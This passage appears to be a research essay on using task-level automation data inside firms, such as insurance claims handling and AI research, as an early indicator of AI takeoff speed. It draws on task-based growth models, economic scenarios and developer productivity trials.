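# Measuring task-level automation inside firms as an indicator of AI takeoff speed

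## Takeoff speed, tasks and what an early indicator must do

AI takeoff usually means a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being able to do a modest share of people's mental work to being able to do all of it, or in which its effects on the economy accelerate sharply. Researchers disagree about whether it would last months or decades. The answer determines how long governments and employers would have to prepare, so advance notice would be useful to them. What could people outside the AI companies watch to tell that progress is about to speed up?

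AI companies have the best view of a takeoff. They use AI for much of their own research and development (R&D), and if better AI speeds up that research, each advance could speed up the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use their new systems internally first, so AI could take over a large part of the research without outsiders seeing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time warning signs as a gap in the field, and calls for dashboards that track more than computing power and test scores. Such a dashboard could include a record of which tasks people have stopped doing because AI now does them. Firms hand work over one task at a time, and the handover leaves traces in usage logs, survey answers and hiring records. How much warning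 those traces give depends first on how one defines takeoff.

### Takeoff measured in tasks

Tom Davidson proposed the measure that most helps here, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. (Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* starts the clock later, at human-level AI, and stops it at AI far beyond that.)

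In Davidson's definition, a cognitive task is any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. That includes nearly all office work and also part of plumbing, since a plumber has to make sense of what is under the sink. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task.

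None of these conditions requires anyone to have actually automated the tasks. If AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, takeoff would already have begun, even if firms had so far automated only 2%.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% starting point, one isolated success such as self-driving vehicles could mark the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to human labour, so 20% of that labour was worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

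Using a simulation that combines economic growth with AI research, Davidson got a median takeoff of 2.9 years, assuming that full automation arrives by 2100. One simulated run in ten took 0.8 years or less, and one in ten took 12.5 years or more. Davidson's personal estimate, which adjusts for what the model leaves out, had a similar median but wider tails, with a one in ten chance of a takeoff shorter than four months. He described those probabilities as "massively in flux", and they date from 2023, so the definition is more useful now than the numbers. Still, an annual statistic could miss a takeoff of 0.8 years altogether.

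Davidson concedes that the percentage of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure in practice, and that the set of tasks keeps changing as new ones appear. He used the size of the AI market to estimate the percentage for 2023. Estimates of that market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, whereas automating even 1% of cognitive tasks should have added around $500 billion a year to world output, so he put the share below 1%. This is a sensible rough check, but it infers what AI could do from what people had bought, and the definition was meant to keep the two separate.

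AI's effects may lag behind its abilities, so it is useful to distinguish two takeoffs. *Capability takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson measures it from 20% to 100%. *Impact takeoff* is the period in which AI's effects on output, work and research accelerate sharply. It could be timed by economic growth, for example as growth rises from 5% to 30% a year. Davidson liked how easy this would be to measure, but chose the task-based definition because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held back output.

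The two can advance at different speeds. Firms take time to reorganise, workers who stand to lose from the change will resist, and people are slow to hand decisions to software even when it is good. A developer might also keep its best system in-house to speed up its own research and sell it only later. In that case the impact would start late and then climb steeply.

### One occupation, task by task

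Insurance claims handling offers good examples of tasks. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, breaks each occupation into tasks. O\*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* lists 29 for an occupation that employed 356,100 people in 2024. Five appear below in shortened form. The second and third columns illustrate what AI might do, and don't report what any insurer has done.

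| Task | AI carries it out | AI helps a person do it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine claim forms to determine coverage | Software compares the form with the policy and decides; an adjuster signs off | Software marks the relevant clauses; the adjuster decides |
| Review police reports, medical records and bills to determine liability | Software reads the file and issues a finding | Software summarises 200 pages; the adjuster makes the finding |
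| Enter payments and reserves on the computer system | Software posts the entries | Software fills in a draft entry for the adjuster to correct |
| Interview claimants, witnesses, police or physicians | Software holds the interview and files a transcript | Software suggests questions |
| Attend mediations or trials | Hard to picture while the other side expects a person | Software prepares the adjuster's notes |

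Each row is a *task*, a unit of work with its own output, such as a coverage decision or a ledger entry. The 29 tasks together make up the *job*. The second column shows *automation*, where AI carries out the task with little human involvement beyond the request and any final check. The third shows *augmentation*, where a person does the task with help from AI.

The columns are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. If the software issues a coverage decision and the adjuster approves it in ten seconds, the task is automated. If the adjuster rereads the whole file before approving, a person is still doing the task and the software is only providing a second opinion, though its log could look the same in both cases.

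*Exposure* is how much of an occupation's work AI is estimated to be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. If an assessor judged AI capable of 15 of the 29 tasks in claims handling and weighted every task equally, the occupation's exposure would be 52%. *Observed exposure* is how much of the work AI does according to usage records. *Task migration* is narrower still, and occurs when a particular firm switches from people to AI as its usual way of doing a task. If an insurer's adjusters try AI on six tasks in a month but still do four of them by hand most of the time, at most two tasks have migrated.

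Task lists also go out of date. According to O*NET OnLine's *Updates* for the occupation, the adjusters' list is based on a 2022 survey of people in the job, and it includes a task that seems even older, preparing reports for the company's data processing department. It doesn't include checking an AI's coverage decisions, though that could become a large part of an adjuster's day. Automation also began before language models, and 41% of the people who answered O*NET OnLine's question about it called their work moderately automated. The level of automation in an occupation is therefore weak evidence about takeoff on its own. Someone looking for early warning would need to know how fast tasks are being automated and whether that rate is increasing.

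### What makes an indicator lead

A *leading indicator* is a measure that reliably changes before the thing it is used to predict. Building permits are a familiar example. Builders get permits before they hire crews, so a fall in permits tends to come before a fall in building work and the wages it pays. Payroll employment is a *coincident* indicator because it moves roughly together with the economy. The average time that unemployed people have been out of work is a *lagging* indicator because it often keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

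The labels leading, coincident and lagging describe an indicator's timing relative to a reference series, which for the OECD is gross domestic product (GDP). In *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, Gyomai and Guidetti (2012) class an indicator as coincident if its turning points typically fall within two months of those in GDP, as leading if they come earlier than that and as lagging if they come later.

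Their first test of a leading indicator is the length and consistency of its lead. They aim for an average of six to nine months with little variation, because a measure that leads one recession by two months and the next by twenty is hard to act on. Next they check for false alarms and missed turning points. They also require an economic reason, not just a correlation, for one thing to come before the other, as there is with permits and building work. Finally, they prefer monthly data that arrive quickly and don't need revising much later.

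An indicator can pass such tests and still give a false alarm. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten data series, including building permits, into a Leading Economic Index for the United States. According to its March 2025 release, *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell Further in February*, the index runs about seven months ahead of turning points in the economy. In December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) reported that the index was signalling a recession, which the Conference Board expected to begin around the end of that year or early in 2023, but no recession came. Under the rule in the 2025 release, the index signals a recession only if it is falling at a rate of more than 4.2% over six months and the weakness is spread across at least about half of its components. Requiring both conditions should reduce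 false alarms but also give somewhat less warning.

Takeoff indicators are much harder to test than business-cycle indicators. The OECD can compare an indicator with every business cycle since the early 1980s and count its correct signals, but no AI takeoff has ever happened, so there is no average lead to calculate and no record of false alarms. The case for any takeoff indicator therefore rests mainly on the causal test, meaning an explanation of why it should move first and whatever evidence there is that the explanation holds at small scale.

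An indicator of takeoff must also resist manipulation, a test that Gyomai and Guidetti could leave out. Building permits cost money, and builders don't apply for them to improve a statistic, but much of the data on AI comes from companies that sell it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unpublished. They also note that test questions can leak into training data, which inflates scores even when no one means to cheat. A manager who sets a target for AI use can likewise raise usage figures without automating any more tasks.

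### Leading what?

The main candidates for early warning are task migration, benchmark scores and revenue. Task migration tracks the work that firms have actually passed to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 5.7 workdays of effort for every human workday, though a day of an agent's running time need not equal a day of a person's work. Benchmark scores record how well AI does on fixed sets of test problems. Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI.

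It makes little sense to ask which of these leads without saying what it should lead. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts, illustrates the problem. Soon after its release, AI models matched the experts on it, while the effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) concludes that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator of automation, but that conclusion may have been premature. A high score with no effect a few months later is a false alarm only if someone had specified the expected lead time beforehand, and for GDPval three years would have been as reasonable a guess as three months. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues treat benchmark scores on research tasks as a leading indicator only of whether AI *could* take over AI research. They propose separate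 measures, such as how researchers spend their time, for whether it has.

Task migration is a late indicator of AI capability. An insurer cannot hand coverage decisions to software until the software can make them, and it will usually wait a while after that. Under Davidson's capability-based definition, takeoff could begin, and a fast takeoff could end, before the claims department changed its routine. But task migration may well be an early indicator of economic effects. Adjusters would stop reading forms before the insurer cut its hiring, and well before any change appeared in national figures for output per worker. Evidence is needed to establish how long that lead is and whether it is steady enough to use.

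AI research is a difficult case because the tasks that AI takes over help build the next model. The share of an AI company's research done by AI lags behind what its current model can do, but it may rise before the next model's capabilities do, unless limited computing power or tasks AI still can't handle hold the work back. This is why Chan and colleagues, writing on intelligence explosions, want governments to consider requiring companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. This measure is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named as a milestone AI companies deciding to keep their models to themselves for a competitive edge in research. After that, neither sales nor public test scores would reflect the strongest systems, and the clearest evidence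 of their use would be in the companies' own records.

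## How a rising share of automated tasks becomes faster growth

Economists usually connect automation to growth through a task model, in which total output is a combination of many tasks that people or machines can do. The effect on total output as machines take over more tasks depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks (*s* below), which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's.

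If *s* is zero, more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and total output equals the output of the scarcest task. An insurer gains nothing from making twice as many coverage decisions if it can't interview any more claimants. As *s* rises, an abundance of one task compensates better for a shortage of another, but as long as *s* is below one, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Economists call the scarce tasks *weak links*.

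### The formula

In a hypothetical claims office, ten people each do one of ten tasks. Every claim needs all ten tasks, and the office settles ten claims a day. AI then takes over five of the tasks and can do as much of them as the office needs. The office still settles ten claims a day if the five people it replaces leave, but it settles 20 if they move to the remaining tasks, because each of those tasks then has twice as much labour.

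That is the case where *s* is zero. For values between zero and one, total output Y is an average of the task outputs *y* that leans towards the scarce ones:

Y = [average of y^(−(1−s)/s)]^(−s/(1−s))

At s = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so total output equals 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals of the task outputs. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. AI then takes over half the tasks and produces so much that the reciprocals of their outputs are practically zero. The freed workers double the output of each remaining task, so those reciprocals fall to 0.5. The average over all tasks is then 0.25, which means total output has risen fourfold.

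The same steps work for any automated share *f* and any *s* below one. The automated tasks drop out of the average, which leaves a share 1−f of the tasks and multiplies output by (1−f)^(−s/(1−s)). Moving everyone into those remaining tasks gives each of them 1/(1−f) times as much labour, which multiplies output by 1/(1−f) again. Together:

Output multiplier = (1−f)^(−1/(1−s))

If the workers don't move, only the first of those gains remains, and the exponent is −s/(1−s).

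| Share of tasks automated | s = 0, workers move | s = 0.5, workers move | s = 0, workers don't move | s = 0.5, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | no gain | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | no gain | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | no gain | 100 times |

These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that AI's output is unlimited and that a displaced adjuster is as useful as anyone else in whatever work is left. But they do show why the share of work that AI has *not* taken over is the quantity to watch. Each halving of that share multiplies output by the same factor, which is two if *s* is zero and four if it is 0.5. Going from 98% automated to 99% therefore multiplies output by as much as going from nothing to 50%.

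A chart of *f* can therefore mislead. If an economy automates ten percentage points of its original tasks every year and *s* is zero, the chart shows a straight line, but output grows by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth, when the unautomated share falls from 20% to 10%. A more informative measure is the time the unautomated share takes to halve, and whether that time is getting shorter.

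### Counting tasks by time or cost

The *f* in the formula is a share of working time or cost. If AI took over 15 of the 29 tasks on the claims adjusters' list, counting tasks would give an *f* of 52%, and the formula, with *s* at zero, would give roughly double the output. But if those 15 tasks had filled only a quarter of the adjusters' day, the correct *f* would be 25%, and output would rise by a third.

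The weights also have to come from spending before the automation. When *s* is below one, a task that becomes very cheap takes up a shrinking share of total spending, so weights based on current spending would make it look trivial. Computers' share of income in US private business, for example, rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

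The speed of automation is easier to measure than its level because workers, by definition, spend their hours on tasks that machines haven't taken over. The yearly automation rate is therefore the share of this year's working hours spent on tasks that AI will have taken over by next year. An insurer could estimate that from timesheets without determining how much of its work computers had taken over since 1950. It would have to subtract hours spent on new tasks, such as checking the AI's decisions.

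### Weak links in seventy years of data

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates the automation rate for the United States. It uses official accounts of output, labour and capital for private business from 1950 to 2023, along with figures for agriculture and four industries. Those accounts don't record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool work it out from the literature.

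Jones and Tonetti first had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector. Each had to be something that people could do and that the sector already did in 1950, such as engine assembly in car making. A new way of doing an old task didn't count as a new task, so tilling a field is one task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-steered tractor. ChatGPT then estimated how far firms had automated each task in a series of years, and they took the unweighted average.

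By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people almost halved twice in those 73 years, from 67% to 19%, falling about 1.7% a year. In computers and electronics, it fell 4.2% a year. In Davidson's median takeoff, the share left to people would halve three times, from 80% to 10%, in less than three years. Davidson counts tasks that AI could readily do, though, and excludes physical work, so the two rates measure different things. Even so, such a takeoff would be far faster than anything in the historical record.

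To turn the automation rate into growth, Jones and Tonetti needed a value for *s*. They chose 0.3, the average in one survey of studies on how easily firms swap capital for labour. Those studies put an upper limit on *s*. They then looked at growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, which was 1.2% a year. Most of that came from automation, since at least 87% of it would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950.

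A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machine gets better at the task. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. This is a good reason to expect the share of automated tasks to rise before output responds. It is weaker if AI suddenly becomes capable of a task at a small fraction of a worker's cost, because the saving would then come with the switch.

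These results all rest on ChatGPT's estimates. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and the March draft still describes the measurement as "heroic". The printed instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate as a check, the machines' lead in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it became negative. The claim that automation drove most past growth could still hold up, but it needs better data.

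The 81% is also hard to reuse because it is a plain average, which weights every task equally. Jones and Tonetti argue that their model calls for equal weights because it accounts for each task's importance elsewhere. But capital earned only 42% of income in 2023, so the count of automated tasks is a poor guide to their share of cost and should not be used as *f* in the formula.

### How much weak links slow things down

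Because of weak links, some huge productivity gains raise total output only a little. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if *s* is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider infinite productivity in cognitive tasks, which they approximate as half of all paid work, worth a third of the economy. With *s* at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth.

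These calculations hold everything else fixed, so they use the formula for workers who don't move. If all the freed resources went to the remaining tasks and were fully useful there, the gain from automating that third of the economy would be 78%. That figure is too high, since an office worker can't replace a power station, but the gap is wide enough to show that where displaced workers go matters as much as what AI can do. The estimate that infinite AI adds less than a fifth therefore applies only to the start of automation, before workers move.

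Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and ideas produce more automation. In their cautious version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the fast version, every machine improves as quickly as computers have, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

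Jones and Tonetti run the cautious version under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, humans keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The long-run outcomes differ greatly, but the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so national accounts would not show during that time which path the economy is on. Data on which tasks humans still do, and why, might distinguish the paths sooner.

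The cautious version is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Under the paper's shortcut, growth eventually explodes if 0.5% plus 1.43 times the automation rate exceeds 3%, which means an automation rate above 1.75% a year. ChatGPT's estimate is 1.7%. If the true automated share in 2023 was 86% instead of 81%, the historical rate would be 2.1%. If it was 76%, the rate would be 1.4%. An error of five percentage points would be unremarkable in an exercise like this, and it could put the economy on either side of the threshold.

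*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the optimists' case against Jones. The fastest scenario in a newer run, which Jones presented in May 2026, has growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that AI that learns across tasks differs from the single-purpose machines of the past, and that general-purpose robots will be able to do ordinary physical work around 2030. Bayesian Investor also argues that *s* matters little once human labour is no longer the weak link, though limits such as energy would remain.

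The objection to extrapolating the old trend is sound, because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents did much work, and an average rate for technologies like tractors and spreadsheets may not apply to agents. The forecast for robots is much more speculative. But Bayesian Investor also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low value of the elasticity *s*, and the formula for workers who move suggests otherwise. In that formula, growth from automation is the automation rate divided by 1−*s*. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 raises growth from 2.1% to 3.4%. Halving the unautomated share every year would raise growth to 100% or more at any *s*. The automation rate can vary far more than *s*, and it can be measured with task data.

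### The Anthropic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, the same Jones and colleagues (2026), applies a task model to the next few years. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Its model sets *s* at 0.5 and assumes AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers.

Its main inputs are the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work done with AI. In mid-2026, AI affected about 14% of tasks, based on usage records for Anthropic's Claude, and the authors assume from Census Bureau surveys of firms that AI did about 10% of the work on those tasks, or 1.4% of the economy's work. The scenarios assume different values for 2030.

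| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI does the work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
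| Annual growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They choose the automated share as an input, so the model can show how automating 30% of tasks would affect the economy but not whether that will happen.

Even in the extreme scenario, output rises much less than under the simple formula. AI automates 27% of the work, which at s = 0.5 would raise output by 88% if AI's output were unlimited and all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. In the model, output rises by 32%. The gain is smaller because AI makes each piece of work it does a little over twice as productive instead of practically free, AI needs capital that is in limited supply, and capital already did part of the economy's work before AI arrived.

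Workers also take time to change occupations. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job switch between cognitive and other occupations, and managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office staff. The extreme scenario assumes that switching gets harder because many people will be looking at once for jobs that don't exist yet. In that scenario, 17.9% of workers from cognitive occupations are unemployed by 2030. Some of the labour that should be strengthening the weak links is therefore idle, so the economy falls somewhere between the two versions of the formula.

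The scenarios should diverge in task data fairly early, whereas almost all of the divergence in the economy comes after 2027. The share of all work that AI does would have to double about every nine or ten months to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, but only every 28 months to reach 4%. The model's adoption curves put the share at roughly 1.9%, 2.8% or 4.5% by mid-2027, with the extreme path already more than twice as high as the modest one. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising, though unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals, according to the article. A recession can hide half a point of growth but is less likely to hide a doubling in the share of work that AI does, provided that someone measures that share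 precisely enough to tell 2% from 4%.

### When AI does the research

So far, outside factors have set the pace at which the automated share rises. Automating AI research could make that rise self-reinforcing, because faster research produces models that can take over more tasks, both in research and in the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues add in their paper on metrics that AI systems doing research could run in many parallel copies, around the clock, and might eventually have better ideas than people do.

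Suppose the unautomated share of all tasks takes 12 months to halve. With no feedback, each later halving also takes 12 months. But suppose each halving also doubles the speed of research, as it would at s = 0 if research tasks were automated at the same rate and the freed researchers moved to the remaining ones. Then the next halving takes six months, the one after that three, then six weeks, and the whole process finishes within two years. Delays in real research would stop the intervals from shrinking forever, but even the first two or three shortened intervals would be striking in the data.

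Davidson's growth model, the source of the 2.9-year median, is built around this loop. It tracks *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and Davidson assumes that more of it lets AI do more tasks. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as automating 20% of cognitive tasks. That increase would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. In the model, effective compute grows faster along the way because investors spend more and AI does a rising share of the research on software and chips.

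Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. The formula with *s* at zero gives similar values, 1.25 and 1.67. In the simulations, the loop shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half. Davidson also expected AI to automate AI research ahead of other fields, so the automated share of research tasks would already be above 20% when the share for the whole economy reached 20%.

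Korinek and colleagues find almost no such effect. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. But their model largely excludes the loop, because research spending is a share of national output and grows only as the economy does, and new ideas never make AI better at automating anything. Any gains from AI improving itself have to be built into the assumptions about AI's productivity. They call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", and these results are not evidence against a fast loop inside AI companies.

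The main objection to the loop is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a company has a limited number of chips. Chan and colleagues list this among the things that could dampen the acceleration, although they still find some speed-up plausible. In the task model, computing power is a weak link, and freed researchers can't strengthen it by moving to it because a person can't do the work of a chip. The formula for workers who don't move therefore applies.

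Suppose people and computing power each account for half the cost of research, and AI makes the supply of labor unlimited. If *s* is zero, research doesn't speed up at all. It becomes 1.35 times as fast if *s* is 0.3, twice as fast if *s* is 0.5, and 16 times as fast if *s* is 0.8. With the number of chips fixed, these are upper limits, however good AI becomes at the work people used to do. In the earlier example, a limit of 1.35 would mean the 12-month halving time could fall to about nine months but no further.

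The reply is that neither the amount of computing power nor what researchers can get out of it is really fixed. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more experiments. An AI with better judgement than human researchers would also waste fewer experiments, which would ease the bottleneck itself. And companies can buy more chips. Hardware research received roughly $100 billion a year when Davidson wrote, a hundredth of what automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth, so there would be plenty of reason to invest. Davidson's model already counts AI's help with chip design.

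This answers the claim that computing power rules out any acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would be large. New chip factories take years to build, and it may take very large training runs to tell whether some ideas work. The dispute depends on the value of *s* in AI research and on how much more a given stock of chips can do with better research. General economic data can't settle either question, but records from AI companies might. If computing power is what limits progress, AI's share of research work could rise from 50% to 90% while improvements of a given size kept arriving at about the same interval. If it isn't, the intervals should start to shrink as the share rises.

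## Why automating a task may leave the workflow unchanged

Inside a firm, an automated task usually still takes up someone's time. Someone has to give the AI the file and the instructions, and someone usually checks the result before it goes further. The growth formulas count this time as zero. If handing over and checking take nearly as long as the task did, the firm gains almost nothing by automating it. How much it gains depends a great deal on who does the tasks just before and after.

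### Chains with one check at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to produce anything. The steps correspond to tasks in O\*NET. A person can do a step manually, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, which the paper calls augmentation. AI can also do a step and pass the result straight to another AI step without a check. Only this counts as automation in the model, though the usual definition also allows a final check. A run of consecutive AI steps is a *chain*, and a person checks only its last step. For example, a data scientist might ask AI for a report. AI would fetch the data, analyse it and write a draft, and the data scientist would check only the draft.

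Suppose *t* is the time it takes to write the request and check the last step, and *q* is the probability that AI gets a given step right. The person repeats the request and the check until every step in the chain comes out right, so the expected human time is:

Human time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each extra step makes the chain more likely to fail but adds no check. Firms in the model choose the mix of manual steps and chains that takes the least human time.

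That choice can give AI a step that people do better. The numbers below come from an example by Demirer and colleagues, with insurance labels added for illustration.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to request and check | AI gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the medical file | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Work out who was at fault | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Write the settlement letter | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the letter is worth giving to AI, and the whole sequence takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps, it gets everything right only about one time in four, but each attempt takes just the four minutes for the letter, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. AI therefore also determines who was at fault, despite being wrong 70% of the time, because having a person do that middle step would interrupt the automated sequence and add back the 25 minutes for the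 medical file.

The model's weak point is its assumption that an adjuster who reads the letter can tell whether AI made a mistake anywhere in the chain. In this example, about three in four letters would contain a mistake, and a well-written letter that blames the wrong driver is easy to approve. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining steps is still worthwhile if longer chains take longer to check, as long as the extra checking takes less time than the extra step would have taken on its own. That condition doesn't address errors that nobody catches, and a firm that worries about them will keep people in the middle of the workflow for longer than the model implies.

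The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps, so exposure is 50% whatever the order. If those two steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and cuts human time from 28 units to 24.2. If they alternate with steps that AI does badly, the firm does best using no AI.

### A claim in five tasks

Suppose an adjuster settles a claim in five tasks of 12 minutes each: logging the claim form, summarising the medical records, deciding coverage, calculating the payment and writing the letter. Each time the adjuster gives work to AI, handing it over takes four minutes and checking the result takes six. AI makes no mistakes in this example, but at first it can do only some of the tasks.

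| Tasks AI does | Doing the rest by hand | Handing over | Checking | Adjuster's total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Form | 48 | 4 | 6 | 58 |
| Form, coverage | 36 | 8 | 12 | 56 |
| Form, coverage, letter | 24 | 12 | 18 | 54 |
| Form, records, coverage, letter | 12 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| All five | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Once AI handles the form, the coverage decision and the letter, three of the five tasks are automated. The adjuster has saved only six minutes per claim, and spends 30 of the remaining 54 on handing work over and checking it. Automating the medical records as well saves 22 minutes. The records come between the form and the coverage decision, so AI can now do all three in sequence, which removes one handover and one check. Automating the payment, the last manual task, saves another 22 minutes and cuts the adjuster's remaining time per claim by more than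 two thirds.

Staffing follows the same pattern. An insurer with ten adjusters and a fixed number of claims would still need nine adjusters after automating three of their five tasks, but only two after automating all five.

Whether the start is slow depends on which tasks AI takes over first. If it had begun with three adjacent tasks (the form, the records and the coverage decision), the adjuster's time would have dropped to 34 minutes instead of 54, even though the number of tasks moved to AI would be three in both cases.

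In many firms, work also passes from one person to another, which takes time. Demirer and colleagues include this in a long-run version of their model, where the firm can change which tasks each job covers. An employer pays a worker for every skill the job requires, even during tasks that use few of them. Splitting the job in two saves some of that pay, but the workers then spend time explaining their work to each other. AI reduces the skills a job requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also reduce the time needed to pass work on, which favours narrow jobs. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Even a firm that has automated a whole chain of tasks still has to decide what its people should do next.

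### Signs of chains in usage data

If chaining matters, AI should do neighbouring tasks more often than expected by chance. Demirer and colleagues tested this by combining 2025 data on which tasks people used Claude for with ratings of which O\*NET tasks AI could speed up. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order workers do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence.

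Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the tasks were shuffled at random. After adjustment for the type of occupation or activity, a task was about four to six percentage points more likely to go to AI if AI also did an adjacent task. That is a sizeable difference, since AI did only 13% of the tasks overall. Tasks two places away had no clear effect.

The study also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. In these processes, steps exposed to AI were less likely to be done by AI if they were scattered through the process. Among O\*NET occupations, scattering had no detectable effect. The catalogue's ordering is more reliable than O\*NET's, but its AI data are thin, because only 4% of its steps were marked as done by AI after they were matched to O\*NET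 tasks.

These findings are consistent with chaining but do not prove that it causes the pattern. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways that the ratings miss. An average of 1.45 tasks per run also means that most runs consisted of a single task, so the data provide little evidence about long chains. The data also predate the agents of 2026, which can carry out much longer stretches of work.

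### Faster tasks and the output that follows

The best evidence on what happens after a task speeds up comes from software development, though early trials found speedups of different sizes. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers finished a JavaScript exercise 55.8% faster with AI, and a trial of 4,867 developers at three companies that found an average productivity gain of 26%.

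A trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, then found the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

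Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Screen recordings showed them spending 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. When they could use AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a gain even though the tasks took longer.

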